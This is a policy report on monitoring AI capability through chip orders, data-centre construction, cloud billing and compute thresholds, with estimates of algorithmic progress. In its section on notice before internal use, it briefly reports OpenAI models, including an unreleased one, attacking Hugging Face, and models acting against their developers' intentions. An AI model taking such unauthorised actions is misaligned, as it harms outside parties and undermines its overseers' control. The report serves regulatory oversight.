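# Using compute, cloud and API usage data to monitor changes in AI capability

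## What records exist, who holds them, and when do they appear?

Monitoring AI capability through compute, cloud and API usage data means checking the commercial and technical records of AI development (chip orders, data-centre loans, power contracts, cloud bills, logs of customer requests) for signs that AI systems have become more capable or are about to. The users of these records would mostly be regulators and the government institutes that test AI models. This monitoring is part of compute governance, a wider field based on the observation that hardware is the hardest part of AI development to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas AI chips are physical goods made by only a few manufacturers, and running thousands of them takes a large building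 and a lot of electricity. The paper also notes that, until an executive order of October 2023, the US government usually learned of an advanced new model only after its developer had announced it.

### The basic terms

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, or the hardware capacity to do that work. The work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, so multiplying speed by time gives the total work. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its top speed.

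An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers by passing data through the model repeatedly, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The first and longest run, on a vast body of text, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model earns rewards for good answers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needs much less compute than the first run. That description has become dated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a "large frontier RL run", which the company restarted on 28 August 2026 after a safety pause.

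Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training takes, but models produce so many answers that inference already used most of the world's AI compute by early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues.

A cloud service rents out computers in distant data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider term "compute provider", which also covers firms such as Meta that supply capacity mainly to their own AI teams. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The seller creates a record by metering those requests, usually in tokens, which are fragments of words.

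### One model, from loan to customer

A hypothetical developer wants to train its next frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the best capability of its time, in a data centre that does not exist yet.

Either the developer or the compute provider that will rent it the machines must first raise the money. The lender's file probably describes the planned site, its cost and the customer whose rent will repay the loan. That file stays with the lender, and less detail is public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of AI companies' funding rounds, debt, revenue and compute spending. The database draws on company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes make false claims. Since many developers rent their hardware, their reported cloud spending can be a rough proxy for the chip-hours they buy.

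The chip maker has a record of the chip order, and often a server builder or reseller does too. Investors see only the maker's total sales each quarter, so they have to guess at individual orders. The site is harder to keep secret because a large data centre needs building permits and a grid connection, and planning files are often public even where the utility's contract is confidential.

Once the machines are running, the compute provider can observe more than anyone else outside the developer. Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already hold the customer's identity and payment details, the type and hours of hardware rented, the power draw, and the volume of traffic between machines. Some also log how heavily each chip is used. By design, providers normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data,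 so a provider can know that a very large job is running without knowing whether the result is any good.

A developer's own staff are the first to learn what a new model can do, sometimes before training has ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own infrastructure, and opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave only a small number of partners access to the model, for defensive security work.

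A model's release also no longer has a single date, so a regulator who asks when a model came out may need two or three answers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got it first, and ChatGPT's paying customers and API developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) had released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

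| Step | Record | Who holds it | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Loan agreement, share sale, rental contract | Lender, investors, developer or compute provider | In part, through announcements, filings and the press |
| Chip order | Purchase order, delivery schedule | Chip maker, server builder, reseller | Rarely; listed chip makers publish total sales |
| Site and power connection | Building permit, grid application, supply contract | Local authority, utility, compute provider | Often the permits and the building work, seldom the contract |
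| Delivery | Shipping and customs papers, hardware inventory | Chip maker, reseller, customs, compute provider | Hardly, apart from trade statistics |
| Experiments | Job logs, chip-hours, bills | Compute provider, developer | No |
| Main training run | Chip-hours, power draw, network traffic; early test scores | Compute provider (usage only), developer (all of it) | No |
| Post-training | The same, with test scores for successive versions | Compute provider (usage only), developer (all of it) | No |
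| Internal use | Inference logs, staff access lists, safety reviews | Developer | Only what the developer discloses |
| Restricted preview | Partner agreements, partners' usage, outside testers' results | Developer, partners, testers (some of them governments) | In part |
| Release | Model documentation, price list, published test scores | Developer, reseller, independent testers | Yes |
| Customer traffic | API requests, token counts, bills | Developer, reseller, customers | Only totals that a developer or reseller publishes |

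Outsiders can see a fair amount at the start, almost nothing from delivery to internal use, and a good amount again at release. Unfortunately, the capability appears during the period when they can see least. Early records, such as loan agreements, describe buildings and machines. They don't establish what will eventually run there, because one cluster may train several models and also answer customers' requests. Records about the model itself arrive when it is already in use.

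Real development is also less orderly than the table implies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model in internal use has no release schedule. Its developer can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems without reaching a point at which an outsider would expect a new record.

### Notice of what?

A regulator who wants early warning has to decide which event the warning should precede. The familiar choice is release, as with crash tests for cars. Warning before release mainly guards against harm caused by users, and it gives people time to test the model, add safeguards and let defenders prepare. Mythos Preview, for example, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the partners who got it first maintain important software.

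But a model can do damage before it has any customers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that employees may misuse a powerful model, or the model may act against its developer's intentions, and that a test scheduled for release comes too late for either. Later evidence supports this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure which the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it had paused access. The same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that the company has not publicly named and has since deactivated. A duty to give notice before release would never have applied to that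 model, but notice before internal use might have given an official the chance to ask how well OpenAI had isolated it.

The argument for notice before training is that model weights can be stolen once they exist. A developer can end the risk from API access or internal use by withdrawing the model from its API or stopping its staff from using it, but it can't rule out theft that way, so METR regards training as by far the least reversible step. Advance notice lets a regulator check the developer's security before there are weights to steal, and gives testers time to prepare. OpenAI's policy similarly requires stronger safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model at its highest cyber risk level.

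Earlier notices are vaguer. A notice given before release can be based on a finished model, and one given before internal use can at least be based on test scores from training. Before training there is a plan, a cluster and a forecast, and the records that could support a notice at that stage are mostly the physical ones in the upper rows of the table.

### Levels, changes and how to measure them

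A single measurement can show how capable the best models are, but showing that they have become more capable takes two dated measurements on the same scale. Much confusion about usage data comes from mixing up levels and changes. A developer with an enormous cloud bill every month is very active, but the bill alone gives no reason to think that anything has changed. If the bill doubles, something has changed, though perhaps only the number of customers. Whether more compute means more capability is a separate statistical question.

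Three measures of capability recur in this field. One is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number for general capability, with harder tests carrying more information about the strongest models. Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in it in June 2026. Merging them helps because, as Epoch AI notes, any single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet pinned at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, and old scores can shift slightly, so a small change is best measured using two figures from the same edition.

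METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the model on over a hundred tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length to find where it crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon reflects the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges clear defects in the measure as a source of early warning: values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, METR skips some models, and it publishes a figure only once the model is public.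 Mythos Preview joined METR's chart on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model and more than ten weeks after internal use began.

The remaining measure is the danger threshold, a capability that a developer names in advance as grounds for stronger precautions. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, on automating AI research, if it compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend but still fell short of this threshold, a conclusion it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish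 when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, after an earlier assessment that it might. A threshold gives regulators a convenient yes-or-no answer about a model's level of capability, but the developer decides the answer, and the date attached to it is the date of that decision.

### Why other people's records matter

For an unreleased model, all of these measures depend on access that only the developer can give. Kwon and Casper describe a one-way flow of information, in which users, researchers and journalists report on a released model whether or not its developer wants them to, while news of an internal model comes out when the company chooses. New laws have begun to call for more disclosure, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that neither California's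 frontier AI law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. It recommends that developers report, among many other things, the share of their internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. A shift of compute towards internal use could show how fast AI is taking over AI research.

A company's self-reported figure has to be taken on trust unless someone else holds a matching record. Heim and colleagues expect self-reports to become less dependable as the incentive to obscure results grows, and they see compute providers as well placed to check them. Suppose a developer says it used a cluster for several small models, which would avoid a reporting duty that one large model would trigger. The provider knows how many chips the developer had and for how long, and can compare the claim with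 the usage it recorded. The developer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter those billing records.

Provider records are most useful as independent evidence when the provider and the developer are separate companies, but at the frontier they are often not fully separate. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them, and some developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would put the same duties on a firm that supplies its own compute. But a developer's records of its own machines are self-reports, which leaves only the records of the lender, the chip maker and the utility as independent evidence. Those records show a good deal about capacity and very little about the models running on it.

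## How closely does training compute track capability?

Loan files, chip orders and power contracts show how much hardware a developer will have. The usual way to predict what its next model will be able to do is to estimate how many FLOP of training compute that hardware will deliver, then infer a level of capability from the estimate. Rules in the US and the EU have relied on this inference from compute to capability to pick out the models that deserve attention. Its accuracy depends a good deal on whether it is applied to all models or only the best.

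### Why regulators count FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for the measure, starting from scaling laws. When researchers train models of the same design with more compute, the models' loss (their error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve, and a lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. Training compute, measured in FLOP, is also easy to calculate, and developers know the figure in advance because they plan runs that cost millions of dollars. A compute provider can check the figure without seeing any code. Cheating is hard because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it is fairly easy to make a strong model do badly on a test. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost. At 2024 rental prices, and on an optimistic assumption, they estimate that a run of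 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high enough threshold would exclude small firms and universities.

For most language models the calculation needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights. The 6 counts the operations each parameter takes part in for each training token: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An official who knows neither number can estimate the total from the hardware, as in the earlier example of the 100,000-chip cluster. If both estimates are available and they differ widely, the official can ask the developer why.

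Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked by a chain of imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between models compute accounts for. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open models that anyone can download, and estimated each model's compute with the formula above. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

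ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute should raise a model's test score from 50% to about 69%.

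Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer effects explained another 14%, and 47% was left unexplained, so differences specific to individual models mattered more than compute. Among major developers alone, compute explained 45% of the variation.

The results are very different at the frontier, where the paper's main finding is that compute explains 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down the scores of the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5.

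Even after controlling for developer and date, models differ widely in how efficiently they turn training compute into test performance. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A regulator who has only a FLOP estimate can use this spread to work out a margin of error. If the spread is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 10th and 90th percentiles are each a factor of √41, or 6.4, from the middle. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like a typical model trained with between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one model in five would fall outside that range. A model expected to score 50% on a test would usually score between 35% and 65%.

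Those margins understate the uncertainty for a regulator who knows only a model's training FLOP, because the regression also accounts for who built each model and roughly when. The margin also depends on the skill. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold, or nearly 14-fold either side of the middle, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Dangerous capabilities such as hacking are also specific skills, so the mathematics result may be the better guide to them.

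### How far to trust the 80–90%

The frontier figure matters more for early warning than the 32%, since new capabilities appear first in the best models, but it is less reliable. The 32% is a share of the variation among hundreds of models, while the 80–90% comes from a calculation for only two and depends on a slope fitted mostly to smaller models. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With the lower slope, the 5,000-fold growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in log-odds, whereas with the original slope it accounts for more than all of it. Two-thirds is still a large share, but it leaves more room for a jump in capability that compute data would not reveal.

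The compute figures for the largest closed models are outsiders' guesses, taken from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and show that compute remains the dominant factor at the frontier when those figures are excluded.

A bigger problem is that the data end in March 2025 and the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. The formula counts post-training only where a developer had disclosed the number of tokens, which few had, and it leaves out the compute a model uses for reasoning. The study therefore describes a period when pretraining, the first long training run on text, produced most of a model's capability, and that period ended at about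 the same time as the data.

Explaining a score afterwards is also much easier than forecasting it. Someone who used the paper's estimates to predict GPT-4.5's score from Llama 2's score, the growth in compute and the effects of better methods would have predicted about 95%, but GPT-4.5 scored 85%. Either it used its compute unusually inefficiently or the estimate of its compute is too high, and a regulator at the time could not have told which.

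Compute may be a better guide to the most that a model could do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the level that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. This ceiling rises steadily with compute, while the scores of models that have only been pre-trained often don't rise from one model family to the next. The ceiling is useful to a regulator worried about the worst case, provided that it doesn't change over time for a given amount of compute.

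### What the count leaves out

The ceiling moves because developers keep finding ways to add capability that add little or nothing to a FLOP count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended counting only pre-training. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each version would be burdensome.

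Reasoning models have gained substantial capability from little extra training compute. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. The extra training likely used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Together with longer reasoning at the time of answering, it raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77% and on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark from 50% to 95%. The essay argues that the scores would barely have risen if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training. On that estimate, a regulator adding up training FLOP would have recorded a rise of under 10% and missed one of the largest improvements of the period. The essay estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Available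 hardware soon limits growth that fast, but by then post-training is a large part of total training compute, so a count of pre-training alone misses that compute as well as the capability it adds.

Distillation causes a different kind of undercount. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model, and so acquires much of the teacher's ability with little training compute of its own. In an early example, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Producing a student takes compute for its own training, for the teacher's training and for generating the teacher's outputs. Regulators typically count only the student's own training, though most of its ability came from the teacher.

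How much distillation matters depends on what the regulator is watching for. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. If the regulator is concerned about new capabilities at the frontier, a developer must first train the larger "teacher" model, and that run is big enough to notice. The small runs that train "student" models matter when the concern is how soon many others can have the same capability, and these runs are far below any threshold. A developer may also train a student on the outputs of another company's model through its API, in which case the only trace of the distillation is in that company's traffic logs.

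Training compute totals can also miss other uses of compute. Developers use models to write training text for other models, and generating that text for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Developers also train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers gave such a grader much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the American executive order of 2023 did not, so the same model could have had a different official total under each.

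Training compute doesn't include inference, which happens after training. A developer can improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model answering in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. That hundredfold saving is an illustration and probably varies a great deal by task. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviewed attaches any duty to inference. Tools also raise capability without adding to training compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gets much of its skill from the software around the model.

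In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that if progress comes from reasoning instead of bigger pre-training runs, laws built around pre-training will become less effective just as the risks grow, and more companies may be able to reach the frontier. He based this partly on reports that the returns from larger pre-training runs were shrinking, which other researchers disputed. His argument doesn't depend on those reports being right, because there is a second route to capability that the FLOP count barely captures.

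The compute used for inference still appears on the provider's bill, but it looks much like compute used to serve customers.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Even if developers counted all the compute they used, the same number of FLOP would produce a more capable model each year, because algorithms and training data keep improving. Researchers express this as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

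The standard figure was about 3, from a 2024 paper that covered models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. Some later estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 3 from a study of open models and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 with the method that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They took 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models and fitted a single capability number for each model and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks, so that a model has a 50% chance on a benchmark exactly as difficult as the model is capable. They then related capability C to training compute F:

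C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Llama models, each built with one set of methods, and then traced how b rose among frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But each family has only four models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. The factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the factor.

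The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through those models. Across a dozen levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under the post, one critic objected that inefficient early models such as Grok 3 exaggerated the gains of later ones. Leaving out the two suspect models still gave 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections remained. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less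 compute in training because they use more on each answer. The critic still agreed that 3-fold a year was too low, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one capability level.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how quickly others can catch up to a level that somebody has already reached, with distillation and all the other advantages of coming second. That is the right measure for judging how long a fixed legal threshold stays meaningful. Forecasting the next frontier model requires the rate at which better methods push the frontier itself, which may well be slower.

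*The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the competing estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also gives reasons to doubt that a single rate exists. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at a very small scale and 26 at thirty times that scale. If many improvements behave like this, some of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from the growth in compute.

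The table takes a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today and applies each rate, assuming that it holds steady.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall | FLOP needed after one year | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ line | Time until the cost falls to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pre-training | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 times the line | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 times the line | 15 months |
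| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | On the line | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Under two-thirds of the line | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | A sixth of the line | 7 months |

Under the lowest estimate, the EU's threshold would keep covering models with this capability for two years. Under the highest, a developer could train one with less compute than the threshold after seven months, and after a year the rented chips would cost little more than $1 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The evidence doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. A regulator who wants to be safe has to plan for the highest estimate and so review the threshold more than once a year.

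### A first filter that has to move

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a two-stage system. Developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government restricts a model only if the tests find them. Compute only determines which models must be tested. Testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and start-ups would be least able to afford them. To address the o1 problem, the article suggests also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or adding a clause to cover models with similar capabilities, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge".

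This reply seems right, though limited. Critics have not found a better measure that is available before training, and even Epoch AI's essay, despite its objections, predicts that frontier capabilities will keep arising where compute spending is highest. A filter can work despite a sixfold error if the regulator sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin. The models it misses will mostly use less compute to reproduce capabilities that an earlier, larger model has already shown.

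A compute threshold is hard to keep current because the reasons for moving it conflict. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review it at least every couple of months. As algorithms improve, regulators may need to lower the threshold to keep catching the same capabilities. But a lower threshold covers many more small developers and overwhelms the regulator, and if large models turn out to be harmless, the threshold should rise. One option Heim and Koessler describe is a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one fixed at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. It would reliably follow the frontier, but as it rose, regulators would stop scrutinizing older capabilities whether or not they had become safe.

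Regulators could instead adjust the compute threshold when tests show that capability has begun to grow faster than compute. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting this kind of change. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

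A filter only has to pick out the models worth testing, whereas an early-warning system has to predict whether the next test result will differ from the last. The margin of error is a serious obstacle to such predictions. Training compute at the frontier has grown about four- to fivefold a year, but an ordinary model can beat or miss the level its compute would suggest by a larger factor, 6.4. A regulator who learns that a developer's next run will be five times larger therefore has good reason to expect a better model but little basis for estimating how much better.

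## How much notice do chip orders, construction and financing give?

A forecast of a developer's next training run starts with the hardware the developer will have, and outsiders can often learn about that hardware long before it is switched on. The amount of notice depends on the type of record. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so its contracts with suppliers are at least a year old when the chips start work. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first giant data center campuses to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI also assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets a roof. Chip sales give the least notice. Chips usually go into use about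 a quarter after they are sold, and chip makers publish each quarter's sales some weeks after it ends, so many of those chips are probably running, or about to run, by the time the figures come out.

Grid connections could give the longest notice, because power lines take longer to build than data centres. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years and a transmission line at about ten. The mismatch forced the utility AEP Ohio to pause new data-centre connections. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users. Developers can avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site, as OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion projects do, according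 to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. For such projects, the early record is an air-quality permit for the turbines, which a different authority holds.

### What company accounts show

The broadest figures are the big cloud companies' total capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and in May 2026 Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of that money goes into leases and power contracts for future capacity and into maintaining old systems. Capital spending in 2026 may therefore not add any compute until later.

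It is also hard to infer any one developer's compute from these totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives only wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. Companies that pay for data centres with their own cash also leave no loan records, though they may come to rely more on outside funding. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at five of the largest companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, and a company in that position has to borrow, draw down savings or sell shares.

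Chip sales are useful for showing how much a search for data centres has missed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) compared the chips sold by the end of 2025, equal to 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with those Epoch AI had located, equal to 5.2 million, or about a quarter. Epoch AI has since added more sites, and its *Methodology* estimates coverage at 46% as of December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. So the best public survey has probably missed more than half of the world's AI compute. The gaps are probably largest among data centres under 100 megawatts (MW) and those outside the US.

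### Estimating compute from cooling fans

Epoch AI starts with news reports, permits and satellite images to estimate a site's capacity. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The generators are usually diesel engines, which need an air-quality permit listing their number and size. Many operators install enough backup for the whole site, so the permit gives a first estimate of its power demand. The permit is a poor guide to power demand at the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than their peak load.

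The cooling units are a better guide because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

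IT power is the electricity used by the computing hardware alone. The whole facility needs about 1.2 times as much at the biggest cloud companies and about 1.4 times as much elsewhere, so the amount of computing at a "one-gigawatt" site depends on whether the figure refers to IT power or the whole facility. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity is 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

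Going from power to chips takes another division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead factor, about 1.74 for many servers, covers the other processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. At that rate, 100 MW would run about 57,000 1,000-watt chips. Epoch AI seldom knows the type of chip, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined speed.

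An official can convert a site's capacity in H100-equivalents into FLOP. Epoch AI put New Carlisle, the campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, at 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. A training run on the whole site for 90 days, at 40% of top speed, would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours.

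Epoch AI says that about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors are larger when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausible for the building's size, and Epoch AI later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans on the outside.

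SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies its own satellite-based model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its model doesn't always agree with Epoch AI's. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

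### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November 2026. The ranges apply the factor of 1.4 in both directions.

| Data centre | User | IT power | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 740–1,450 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 680–1,320 MW |
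| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. The figures also cover only capacity, so they don't show how much power a site draws on a given day or how many different jobs it is running. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, followed by an expanded New Carlisle at 1,925 MW.

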